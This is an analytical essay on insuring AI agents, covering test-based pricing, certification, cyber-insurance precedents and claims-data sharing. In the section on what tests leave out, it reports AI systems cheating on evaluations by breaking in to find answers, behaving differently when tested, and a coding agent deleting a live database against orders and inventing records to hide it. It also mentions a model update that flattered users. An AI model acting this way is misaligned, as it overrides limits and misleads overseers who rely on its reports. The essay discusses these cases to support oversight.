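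The last adjustment, for accumulation risk, is the most uncertain. For now the proposal relies mostly on low coverage limits and on excluding losses that start in the underlying model, including those from facts it makes up. That exclusion could remove much of the coverage a buyer wants. To apply it, a claims adjuster might have to rerun the conversation on the underlying model alone, then inspect the customer's data and instructions, to find the source of the error.

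### A customer-service agent

All the figures in this example are invented. A retailer uses an agent to answer customers and issue refunds, and wants cover for promises the agent makes in error. It expects 5 million conversations a year. The insurer simulates 20,000 conversations, and in 40 of them the agent promises something the retailer's rules do not allow. The insurer estimates, from claims over mistakes by human staff in all sectors, that one wrong promise in fifty leads to a claim and that a claim costs $1,500 on average.

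The insurer multiplies the expected loss by 1.2 because no person approves the refunds, by 0.9 because mistakes in retail tend to be cheaper than average, and by 1.25 for accumulation risk. It then allows for a 10% profit margin. After seeing the quote, the retailer installs a safeguard that checks each promise against its written policy before the customer sees it, and the insurer repeats the test.

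| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong promises in 20,000 test conversations | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong promises expected in a year | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Claims expected in a year | 200 | 50 |
| Expected loss | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| After the system adjustment (× 1.2) | $360,000 | $90,000 |
| After the sector adjustment (× 0.9) | $324,000 | $81,000 |
| After the accumulation loading (× 1.25) | $405,000 | $101,250 |
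| Premium (÷ 0.9) | $450,000 | $112,500 |

The safeguard saves the retailer $337,500 a year in premium, so it is worth installing if it costs less than that. In this example, the price depends on the policyholder's conduct, which is not possible under silent cover.

The discount is probably too large. Because the formula multiplies its terms together, cutting wrong promises by three quarters also cuts the accumulation charge by three quarters, from $81,000 to $20,250. But the safeguard may do nothing about a defect in the underlying model that affects thousands of policyholders at once. If the insurer kept that charge at $81,000, the premium with the safeguard would be $180,000. The second test already reflects the safeguard, so a further discount under "system specifications" would count it twice. The formula also leaves out the insurer's running expenses.

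### What the tests leave out

Nobody yet knows how well test scores predict claims. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the first, labour-intensive years of auditing will have to show which tests are most predictive and which safeguards reduce losses.

One reason the retailer's premium could be wrong is chance. An agent that failed 10 times in 20,000 conversations could easily have a true rate of 5 to 18 failures per 20,000, which would put the right premium between about $56,000 and $200,000. The insurer can narrow that range by running more simulations, but they can't test the assumption that one wrong promise in fifty leads to a claim, because that depends on how often real customers sue. If the true figure were one in ten, the premium should have been five times as high.

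Rare failures are even harder to estimate. If the insurer also looks for leaks of customer records and finds none in the 20,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 3 in 20,000. That rate would still allow 750 leaks a year at 5 million conversations. To rule out more than five a year with the same confidence, the insurer would need about 3 million simulated conversations without a leak. An insurer can therefore use failure counts to estimate frequent, modest losses, but can learn very little from them about the probability of a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues apply the method mainly to businesses that build on or use other companies' models, and treat disasters caused by the most advanced models as a separate problem.

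Red teaming doesn't fill the gap because it shows what an attacker could achieve, not how many attackers will try. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

A model that can tell a simulation from a real customer may also behave differently when tested, so a good score may describe only its behavior in simulations. Or it may cheat, as OpenAI's models tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. Even outside a test, an agent's account of its work can be false. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite orders to change nothing, and invented about 4,000 records that concealed the loss. An insurer can reduce these problems by comparing test results with independent logs of what the agent does for real customers.

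### Usage data during the policy

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already hold many of those logs, because their customers' agents send requests to their models. Trout and colleagues want insurers to start with frequent audits and later get usage data directly from model providers and cloud companies. The data could include the number of requests, the model version, whether the customer has switched off the provider's content filters, and how often the agent moves money or changes other systems. This would resemble car insurance that tracks a customer's driving.

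Such data would let the insurer adjust the premium during the year. If the retailer's traffic doubled, its expected claims would double too, and an insurer that had set the price by company size would miss this. The insurer might also notice if a customer-service agent began giving financial advice, and it would know when the underlying model changed. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Test results from before that update would have been of little use for predicting how an agent running on the model would behave that week.

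Model providers have reasons both to share logs with insurers and to withhold them. Cheaper insurance would help them sell to businesses, but the logs could show that their model was at fault for a loss. Customers may also not want insurers to see the instructions they give their agents.

AIUC has used public data to estimate whether failures are growing as fast as usage. Its incident index for 2023 to 2025 averages four series: publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, which include the number of banned accounts. Its usage index combines active users, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on models. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the two years.

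Trout and colleagues doubt that the data can support strong conclusions. There are only three yearly data points, and some series have no figures for 2023. The incident index combines actual harm, misuse that companies blocked, and unproven legal claims. Press coverage affects which incidents become public, and Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing, which would exaggerate the improvement. Most of the usage series cover consumers, but the proposal is mainly about businesses.

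The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 versions recalculated with one or two series left out. So no single series explains the result, but a bias that several of them share still could. The ratio fell much less in the only comparison within a single company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by an eighth, although better detection may have raised the count of actions and reports.

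Even if the index is right, recorded incidents nearly quadrupled in two years. The index also gives a wrongful-death suit the same weight as any other lawsuit, so it can't show whether losses are becoming more severe. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are becoming more severe.

### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to certify agents through this kind of testing. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Trout and colleagues compare how AIUC-1 and three other standards deal with invented facts. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source material, and the agent must pass an outside test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework recommends safeguards but requires none. The Cloud Security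 Alliance's standard has only a general control for invalid outputs, and the international standard ISO 42001 does not mention invented facts. Of the four, only AIUC-1 sets pass marks for performance. AIUC employees helped write this comparison, though co-authors from other organisations reviewed it.

A company that wants the certificate hires an accredited auditor to examine its policies and records. Schellman was the first such auditor, and the British standards body BSI advertises the same service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and repeats them every quarter between annual audits. It also revises the standard quarterly, while the international standard will probably be revised about every five years. A company with AI governance already in place may need only five to ten weeks to qualify, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

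A certification audit gives the insurance underwriter test results and a list of working safeguards. The insurance described in *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast episode with an AIUC founder and a Schellman auditor, comes through Lloyd's. However, an insurer may cite a policyholder's lapse in compliance with the standard as grounds for refusing a claim.

The arrangement gives AIUC several roles that could conflict. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares it to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. But established insurers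 put up the money for its policies, so they would pay claims first. AIUC would suffer if those insurers withdrew, but that could take years, and in the meantime each certificate may bring in a new customer.

Certification could also become a formality. The customer chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Because the standard does not define "AI agent", the customer decides which system to certify and can leave out a riskier one. Zeltser adds that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. For example, according to CompliancePoint's summary, the society requirements call for companies to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. The quarterly tests make AIUC-1 harder to fake than a purely written audit, but for catastrophic misuse a certificate may show only that a company has described its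 precautions.

### Electrical fires and car crashes

Insurers have tested new technologies before. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. UL wrote standards, tested products and put its mark on those that passed. No general law required the mark, but insurers and shops came to expect it. Building codes later required products certified by UL or a similar body.

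The evidence that UL reduced harm is suggestive. Trout and colleagues cite UL's 1996 standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. The American electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. Government engineers had estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27%. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from the device rather than from newer wiring or safer appliances.

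The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers set up in 1959, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Manufacturers redesign cars to improve their scores, and regulators can then raise the legal minimum. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from the 2010–2016 model years than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to changes that the ratings prompted. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* claims that the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. That is weaker evidence, because the institute was founded more than halfway through the century, and better roads and medical care also saved lives.

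A lamp or a car changes little after it leaves the factory, so one test stays informative for years. Researchers can also compare a car's crash rating with what happens in real crashes. But an AI agent can change whenever its owner gives it a new tool or its provider updates the model, and insurers have few claims against which to check its test scores.

### California's SB 813

California has created an official route for independent testing, but it gives companies no protection from lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect in January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven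 expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer or user of AI has to hire one.

These auditors may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. They must also manage financial conflicts of interest. It is unclear whether a company like AIUC could qualify, because even if its testing fee is fixed, it may gain an insurance customer when a company passes. The agency will have to decide whether that compromises AIUC's independence.

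In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard that the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable either. An earlier version went further. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models, which the final law leaves out. (Fathom, the organisation that Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source, also has a co-author on Trout's proposal.)

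An insurer might still charge an audited company less, because the audit could help the company defend itself in court. But the law does not specify which side the evidence favours. If the auditor found a fault and the company ignored it, the victim's lawyers could presumably use the audit too.

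## Cyber insurance as the nearest precedent

Insurers have been trying to price cyber risk for about three decades, but it changes faster than their claims records can reflect. Supporters and critics of AI insurance both treat cyber insurance as the closest precedent, and they draw opposite lessons from it.

### From silent cover to continuous scanning

At first, companies had only silent cover for hacking, much as most now have for AI, which could lead to long disputes. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through companies' networks. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts its worldwide cost at roughly $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the two sides settled only in January 2024.

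Most early policies written specifically for cyber losses covered little besides breaches of personal data. Insurers had some figures on these breaches because American states required companies to report them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers later added other incidents, including ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them.

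Insurers mostly judged applicants by a long annual questionnaire. A firm could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had left it off the one account an attacker needed. Because insurers learned so little from the answers, they set most premiums by revenue or sector. Some gave discounts for good security, but many firms that improved their security did not pay less.

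Then ransomware claims jumped, and insurers doubled or tripled many policyholders' premiums. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff worked from home on poorly protected computers and criminals exploited the public's fear. American insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums spent on claims, did rise sharply in 2020 and 2021. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019. If they are right, the pandemic explains only part of it.

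Insurers responded by raising prices and requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of intrusion. Many now scan a customer's internet-facing systems from outside, before and during the policy, and some get security data from cloud companies. A scan takes minutes, so insurers can afford to sell small policies, though they still review large companies by hand. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to roughly their earlier levels.

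Trout and colleagues think competition made insurers slow to require security controls. When insurers are cutting prices to win business, an underwriter who demands better security may lose the customer to one who does not. They argue that reinsurers or regulators could have lessened the ransomware surge by imposing minimum requirements on everyone.

The market is still small. Trout and colleagues put worldwide premiums at $16 billion a year, about half of which insurers pass on to reinsurers. A business with cyber cover recovers on average 28% of the cost of a breach. After thirty years of cyber insurance, nobody seems to know the size of cyber losses to within a factor of ten. Trout and colleagues say that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses and that those losses run to tens of trillions of dollars, but both claims cannot be true of the same year. Even if insurers paid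 out the whole $16 billion, and that covered only 1% of the losses, the total would be $1.6 trillion.

### The sceptics' case

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers did little to make their customers safer and would probably do worse with AI. They attribute much of this to missing data. Apart from breaches of personal data, American companies had no general duty to report cyber incidents, and most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers eventually built up claims records, but attackers changed their tactics, and the older claims were little help in predicting the ransomware surge. Congress did not pass a reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, and Schwarcz and Wolff think it could have done so twenty years earlier if officials had not assumed that insurers would collect the data.

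Competition also discouraged insurers from inspecting customers' networks closely. Brokers and customers preferred questionnaires to inspections by engineers, and many insurers kept using questionnaires for fear of losing business. As a result, premiums did little to reward better security.

Insurers also required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication without good evidence about which prevented the most losses. Their claims files often lacked this evidence, partly because lawyers kept findings about a victim's safeguards out of writing. Trout replies that insurers now agree on several controls, which in his view proves that lasting precautions exist. But agreement is weak evidence that the controls work, since insurers can copy one another's requirements without testing them.

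Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that an insurer in this position will tend to help its customers limit their legal liability without doing much to reduce the underlying danger. They expect the same with AI, including symbolic safeguards that look good in court. The data may be even worse than for cyber insurance, because if a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and could be frequent enough for insurers to model.

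They prefer reporting laws such as California's SB 53 of 2025, which requires large developers to disclose risks and safeguards. The law caps fines at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Trout also welcomes SB 53, but would combine it with strict liability.

Schwarcz had already made a broader argument in 2022 with another legal scholar, Kenneth Abraham, so the two critiques are not fully independent. Abraham and Schwarcz disputed the view that insurance can substitute for safety regulation. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue defend that view in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They argue that government regulators usually have no advantage in gathering information and earn nothing extra for good results, while an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk.

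Abraham and Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers call loss prevention only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. If a firm stops maintaining its backups after buying cover, and the insurer then makes backups a condition of the policy, the firm ends up about as careful as it was before it bought cover. They see even a deductible as simply a part of the loss that the firm has not insured. To count as regulation, the insurer's efforts would have to make the firm safer than it would have been without insurance.

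Cyber insurance has trouble passing that test because companies already have a strong reason to protect themselves. Much of the cost of a ransomware attack falls on the company attacked, which loses sales and must rebuild its systems. The same is less true of AI catastrophes, because a judgment-proof developer has too little reason to protect outsiders. An insurer therefore has more room to improve the developer's precautions. It may not know how to do so, though, and the sceptics' evidence from cyber insurance still applies to that problem.

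### What loss ratios can show

The sceptics also made their case on the website Lawfare, in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), and Trout replied there. The later report by Trout and colleagues provides most of the statistics in favour of cyber insurers. It ranks the twenty largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio. The best quartile averaged 29% over what the report calls eight years, although its chart covers only 2018 to 2024. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues infer that better underwriting and loss control led to fewer and smaller claims.

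Chance could account for some of this. Each quartile contains only five of the twenty insurers, and sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best five and the worst five. If all twenty were equally skilful and their loss ratios varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would still average about 53 points below the worst five. The wider gap in 2020 is also weaker evidence than it seems. A 40% rise in every insurer's claims, with premiums unchanged, would widen a 53-point gap to 74 points without any insurer getting better or worse relative to the others.

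Skill probably explains part of the difference too. Trout and colleagues point to Beazley and Corvus, specialist insurers that combine cover with security services and report low loss ratios. But a skilful insurer can also lower its loss ratio by choosing safer customers, without preventing any attacks. Suppose two insurers each collect $100 million in premiums and pay $60 million in claims. One learns to spot the most vulnerable companies and swaps them for its rival's safer customers. It now pays $30 million in claims and the rival pays $90 million. Their loss ratios differ by 60 percentage points, but total claims are still $120 million.

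Higher prices also lower the loss ratio. An insurer that doubles its premiums and keeps the same customers halves its ratio. Trout himself says that a ratio below 40% suggests overpricing, and the best quartile's ratio is 29%.

Selection can still reduce harm if companies improve their security to avoid being turned away. This is plausible because more insurers have made multi-factor authentication a condition of cover. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often attackers broke into similar insured and uninsured companies, before and after the new conditions. Loss ratios are not enough because they contain no information about uninsured companies.

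A German survey comes closer because it compares insured firms with the whole economy. Over four years, the insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70%, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. If the insured firms' losses had also risen by about 250%, they would have ended up about twice as high as they did.

Trout and colleagues take these figures from Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance. They mention no adjustment for the size or security of the firms. Companies that buy insurance may have been more cautious from the start, and insurers may have refused the riskiest ones. Attackers may also have moved on from well-defended insured firms to uninsured ones. That would slow the growth of insured firms' losses and speed it up for everyone else, so the comparison would exaggerate the benefit to society. The survey is better evidence than the loss ratios that insured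 firms fared well, but it does not establish that insurance was the reason.

### When ransom cover attracts criminals

Moral hazard ordinarily concerns the policyholder's behaviour, but insurance can also change the behaviour of people outside the contract, which is called third-party moral hazard. Kidnapping is the classic case, because criminals have more reason to seize a person whose insurer will pay the ransom. Trout cites anecdotal evidence that bans on kidnap insurance may have reduced kidnappings, though he says insurers have worked hard to contain the problem where such cover is legal.

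Suppose a ransomware attack costs a gang $50,000 and the gang demands $200,000. If one victim in five pays, the gang can expect $40,000, so the attack is not worth making. If insurance raises the share that pays to two in five, the gang can expect $80,000, which is more than the attack costs. Gangs that cannot tell which companies are insured will also attack uninsured ones, so those companies are harmed by other companies' insurance.

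*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) describes a cycle in which insurers' ransom payments fund more sophisticated hacking, which increases demand for insurance. Avraham and Porat worry that insurers might even take steps that raise cyber risk. Other scholars dispute that, and an insurer facing claims like those of 2020 had an obvious reason to want fewer attacks, but the cycle could occur even if insurers didn't intend it.

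AI insurance has the same weakness when a criminal can expect money from the policy. A gang that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, might demand payment not to publish them. A policy that reimbursed the developer for that payment would make such a theft more attractive. Liability cover can have a milder effect of the same kind. Trout notes that courts in many places award larger damages when the defendant is insured, so generous cover could encourage more people to sue.

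The effect should be much weaker for many of the worst kinds of misuse. Somebody who uses an AI system to make a biological weapon wants casualties and gets no money from the developer's insurance. The effect doesn't arise for accidents, because they involve no attacker. Deepfake fraud falls somewhere in between. The victim usually pays the fraudster before any insurer hears about it, so the main danger is that an insured company checks its transfers less carefully, which is ordinary moral hazard.

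### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, which crashed millions of Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. There was no attacker, and the affected companies had little in common except the software they used, which made the outage an almost pure example of accumulation risk.

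The total cost is uncertain. Trout puts it at tens of billions of dollars worldwide, while Trout and colleagues give the same range for the United States alone. Early estimates of the insured loss ran from $400 million to $1.5 billion, which would be 2% to 7.5% of a $20 billion total.

The usual terms of cyber policies can explain a gap of that size. Many businesses have no cyber policy, and some policies cover attacks but not a supplier's mistake. Cover for lost business often starts only after a waiting period of several hours. Policies also tend to have sublimits, which are lower maximum payouts for particular kinds of loss, including losses that begin at a supplier.

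Suppose a supplier's failure took a retailer's systems down for 24 hours and the retailer lost $100,000 an hour, or $2.4 million. A ten-hour waiting period would leave $1.4 million to claim, and a $500,000 sublimit for supplier failures would cap the payment at 21% of the loss. If companies with cover like this suffered a quarter of all losses and the rest were uninsured, insurers would pay about 5% of the total.

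Insurers bore a much larger share of the losses from NotPetya, about $3 billion, or 30% of Trout's $10 billion total. The two events differed in many ways. For example, NotPetya destroyed data, while most computers that CrowdStrike crashed were recoverable. But silent cover probably also raised insurers' share, because some of the largest NotPetya claims, like Merck's, fell on property policies that had no cyber sublimits.

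Trout takes the calm after both events as a sign that insurers had priced cyber catastrophes fairly well. American cyber insurers' loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, and premiums rose little after CrowdStrike. The 2017 figure is weak evidence because cyber policies can hardly have paid most of the $3 billion in claims. That sum equals almost a fifth of today's worldwide cyber premiums, and the market was far smaller in 2017. After CrowdStrike, premiums could stay low because policyholders bore most of the loss. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and sublimits contributed to insurers' good results.

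In 2023 the cyber insurer Coalition estimated that a cyber disaster expected once in 250 years would cost insurers $30 billion in the United States, twenty times the highest estimate for the CrowdStrike outage.

### From a security update to a shared model

A defect in a widely used AI model could spread in a similar way. The developer can change the model for every customer at once, as CrowdStrike did with its software, and the customers may not know that they all depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues point out that a company's employees may also fall for a trick but, unlike copies of one model, do not all receive the same psychological update on the same day. An attacker who finds wording that makes one copy leak data could try it on thousands of companies.

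Other features should make AI easier to insure than hacking. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many AI failures are accidents in which nobody deliberately evades the safeguards. An insurer can also test the model directly for defects, whereas an outside scan of a company's network cannot show whether its staff would open a malicious email.

But the losses from a defective model could be harder to contain. The CrowdStrike crashes were obvious at once, and CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update within hours. A model that had become slightly worse at checking drug interactions might give bad advice for months before anybody noticed, and lawsuits could follow years later. A waiting period measured in hours limits claims for an outage but would not limit claims from injured patients.

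Insurers would also have to decide when several claims count as a single loss. Policies define this in aggregation clauses, which often rely on how close the claims are in time or place. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a thousand customers the same wrong advice, each customer wins $5,000, and the bank's policy has a $10,000 deductible per loss. The insurer pays nothing if each claim is a separate loss, but $4.99 million if the shared defect makes them one loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should state in advance whether, for example, similar false answers from one bad dataset count as one loss.

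## Sharing claims and incident data

Cyber insurers went without shared incident data for decades, which both supporters and critics of the market regret. American anaesthetists persuaded their insurers to share claims data, and Trout and colleagues present the resulting Closed Claims Project as a model for AI insurance.

### The Closed Claims Project

In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors with malpractice insurance in the United States but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injuries, and their premiums were rising sharply. Nobody had good national figures on what was going wrong, because serious accidents are so rare that even a group of hospitals has few of them. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), started several safety programmes. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999)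 describes one of them, a study of insurers' files directed by Frederick Cheney.

A closed claim is one that the patient has dropped, the parties have settled or a court has decided. The file typically holds the hospital records, statements from the staff, expert reviews and the amount paid. The first insurers to open their files were a group of doctor-owned companies and St. Paul, a large commercial insurer, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986). By 1999 the study had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers, which insured about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 practising US anaesthetists.

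The reviewers were practising anaesthetists who volunteered. They read the files at the insurers' offices and used a standard form to record the injury, its cause and whether the care had been appropriate. A project investigator then checked each form. If he questioned a judgement, he asked a second investigator, and if they disagreed, all three investigators discussed the case. The database named no patient, doctor, hospital or insurer, and nobody could match an entry to its original file.

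This design probably made it easier for insurers to agree to share their files. The disputes were over, so sharing a file could no longer hurt the defence. The ASA, which was not a competitor, held the data and paid for the work. Many of the insurers were owned by the doctors they covered, who wanted fewer accidents as well as lower premiums.

In 14 of the project's first 900 claims, a young, healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Staff had managed every arrest properly, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. The investigators suspected that chest compressions were not pushing enough blood to the brain, because the anaesthetic had also blocked the nerves that keep blood vessels tight, and they advised doctors to give adrenaline early. The average insurer in the project contributed about 114 claims, so at the same rate it would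 have had one or two of these cases, too few to show a pattern.

Breathing problems were a much bigger category. In these cases, too little air reached the patient's lungs, the doctor put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe, or the tube was hard to insert. Two devices could catch the first two problems in time. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the tube is in the windpipe. The ASA came to require oximeters during surgery and in the recovery room, and a carbon dioxide test to confirm the tube's position. It also wrote guidelines for difficult intubations. Cheney says his project's files were the only national evidence at the time, but he does not claim that the ASA would have done nothing without the project.

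Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reports that some insurers agreed to discount premiums for anaesthetists who followed the ASA's monitoring standards. Trout and colleagues put the reductions at 15–25%. APSF reports that one Alabama insurer took 20% off the premium from July 1990 if a doctor agreed to use both devices and document their use. A Californian insurer went further and began writing the ASA's standards into its policy for anaesthetists, according to APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*.

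A Colorado insurer published safety guidelines but did not require or pay doctors to follow them. Its claims still fell, and it cut premiums. The lower premiums of those years were therefore partly a reward for individual conduct, as in Alabama, and partly a general reduction that a careless doctor would also have received.

### How much of the improvement was the project's doing

Death and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s, according to *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001). Trout and colleagues also cite a fall in mortality from one death in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and say experts widely regard the project and mutual insurers as a major cause of the decline.

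The first figure is a share of claims, so it could fall even if patients were no safer. Suppose 56 of 100 claims in the 1970s were for death or brain damage. If that number stayed at 56 while minor claims rose from 44 to 119, the share would drop to 32%. Cheney says his data cannot rule this out, because the project has no data on how many anaesthetics its doctors gave. He infers a real decline from the fall in premiums, which is reasonable but indirect.

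The mortality figure depends on what counts as an anaesthetic death. American death certificates from around 2000 name anaesthesia as the underlying cause of about 34 deaths a year and as a contributing factor in another 281. Counting both groups makes the rate nine times as high as counting only the first, so comparing studies that use different definitions could show a tenfold change that mostly reflects the definitions. They seem unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the precise multiple is not very reliable.

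Much else changed at the same time. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists Jeffrey Cooper's study of anaesthetic mishaps in the late 1970s, an alarming television documentary in 1982, monitoring guidelines from the Harvard hospitals, and better devices. The Colorado insurer credited its improvement to guidelines from about 1986, two years before the project published its analysis of the 14 cardiac arrests. Pierce's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* adds better training and more qualified staff. Pierce thought that standards and monitors deserved considerable credit, but that the precise reasons might never be known.

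The pattern of claims suggests that the monitors worked. Breathing problems fell from 36% of claims to 14%, and undetected misplaced tubes almost disappeared. Difficult intubations, which a monitor cannot prevent, stayed fairly constant. Randomised trials only partly support this conclusion. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* reports that oximeters reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33–67% but had no significant effect on deaths, though none of the trials was large enough to detect such an effect.

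The project therefore deserves credit for showing which accidents mattered most and for giving the ASA evidence for requiring devices that already existed. It probably sped up their adoption, but it does not deserve sole credit for the tenfold fall. The later record also shows less improvement than the early one. *Closed claims' analysis* (Metzner, Posner and colleagues, 2011) reports that death accounted for 26% of claims and permanent brain damage for 9%, a combined share slightly above that of the 1990s.

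An AI version of the database would need to add claims much faster. Claims took an average of about five years after the injury to enter the original one, and an AI incident from five years ago would predate ChatGPT.

### Why insurers and AI companies hold back

In a new market, an insurer with loss data can sell policies that its rivals don't know how to price. Trout and colleagues expect this advantage to fade quickly in AI, where data goes out of date within months, and they conclude that nearly all insurers would do better by sharing their data.

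A hypothetical game shows why that may not persuade them. Insurers A and B each gain $3 million from seeing the other's data, and each loses $2 million of competitive advantage by sharing its own.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | Each gains $1 million | A loses $2 million, B gains $3 million |
| A withholds | A gains $3 million, B loses $2 million | Neither gains anything |

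Each insurer does $2 million better by withholding, whatever the other does, so neither shares, even though both would be better off if both did. Faster-moving technology, which makes data stale sooner, doesn't obviously help. If the data loses half its value, the gain from receiving it falls to $1.5 million and the loss from giving it away falls to $1 million, so withholding is still better. Staleness encourages sharing only if it reduces the giver's loss more than it reduces the receiver's gain, to the point where giving costs almost nothing.

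AI companies also worry that an honest report could become evidence against them. Legal privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers in confidence, and often also the findings of investigators whom the lawyers hire to prepare for a lawsuit. After an accident, a company therefore has good reason to run the investigation through its lawyers and keep the report from outsiders, since disclosure may end the protection. Privilege does not usually cover the underlying facts, so a victim can still demand the logs. But other companies lose the explanation of why the accident happened, which is the part they could learn from. Trout and colleagues cite *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) as evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information.

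The anaesthetists avoided much of this problem by waiting until a claim had closed. Waiting would work less well for AI. An anaesthetic accident usually injures one patient, but a defect in a model can injure thousands of people who sue at different times, so a file on the first settled case could help everyone who sues later.

Companies also fear antitrust law, which forbids competitors from coordinating on prices or terms. This is a weak excuse for American insurers to keep claims data private. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 largely exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. Trout and colleagues say the act lets insurers pool claims data, but see antitrust law as more of an obstacle to agreements on policy wording or minimum security requirements, and want reinsurers, industry bodies or regulators to organise those. AI developers cannot rely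 on the exemption because they are not in the business of insurance. If they met to share incident reports, they would have to keep prices and product plans out of the discussion.

Some of the data should be less sensitive than records of hacking. Trout and colleagues point out that sharing how often a chatbot invents facts would not expose personal details or help an attacker. But a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous to circulate, so the incidents that matter most for catastrophic risk may be among the hardest to share.

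### Ways to make sharing worthwhile

A pool can change insurers' incentives by showing its results only to those that contribute. In the example, A gains $1 million by joining if B joins, and loses nothing by joining if B stays out, because B then sees none of A's data. The major cyber insurers founded a similar pool, CyberAcuView, in 2021. The company combines members' data and gives them the analysis. Trout and colleagues want an AI equivalent that also draws on public reports and lawsuits.

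The rule works less well when insurers differ in size. A market leader that would receive data worth $1 million from its rivals and give them data worth $4 million stays out, so the pool lacks the best data. Members can also contribute late or leave out awkward details. And a pool of claims contains only losses that policyholders noticed and claimed for, while AI agents often give wrong answers that look plausible and go unnoticed.

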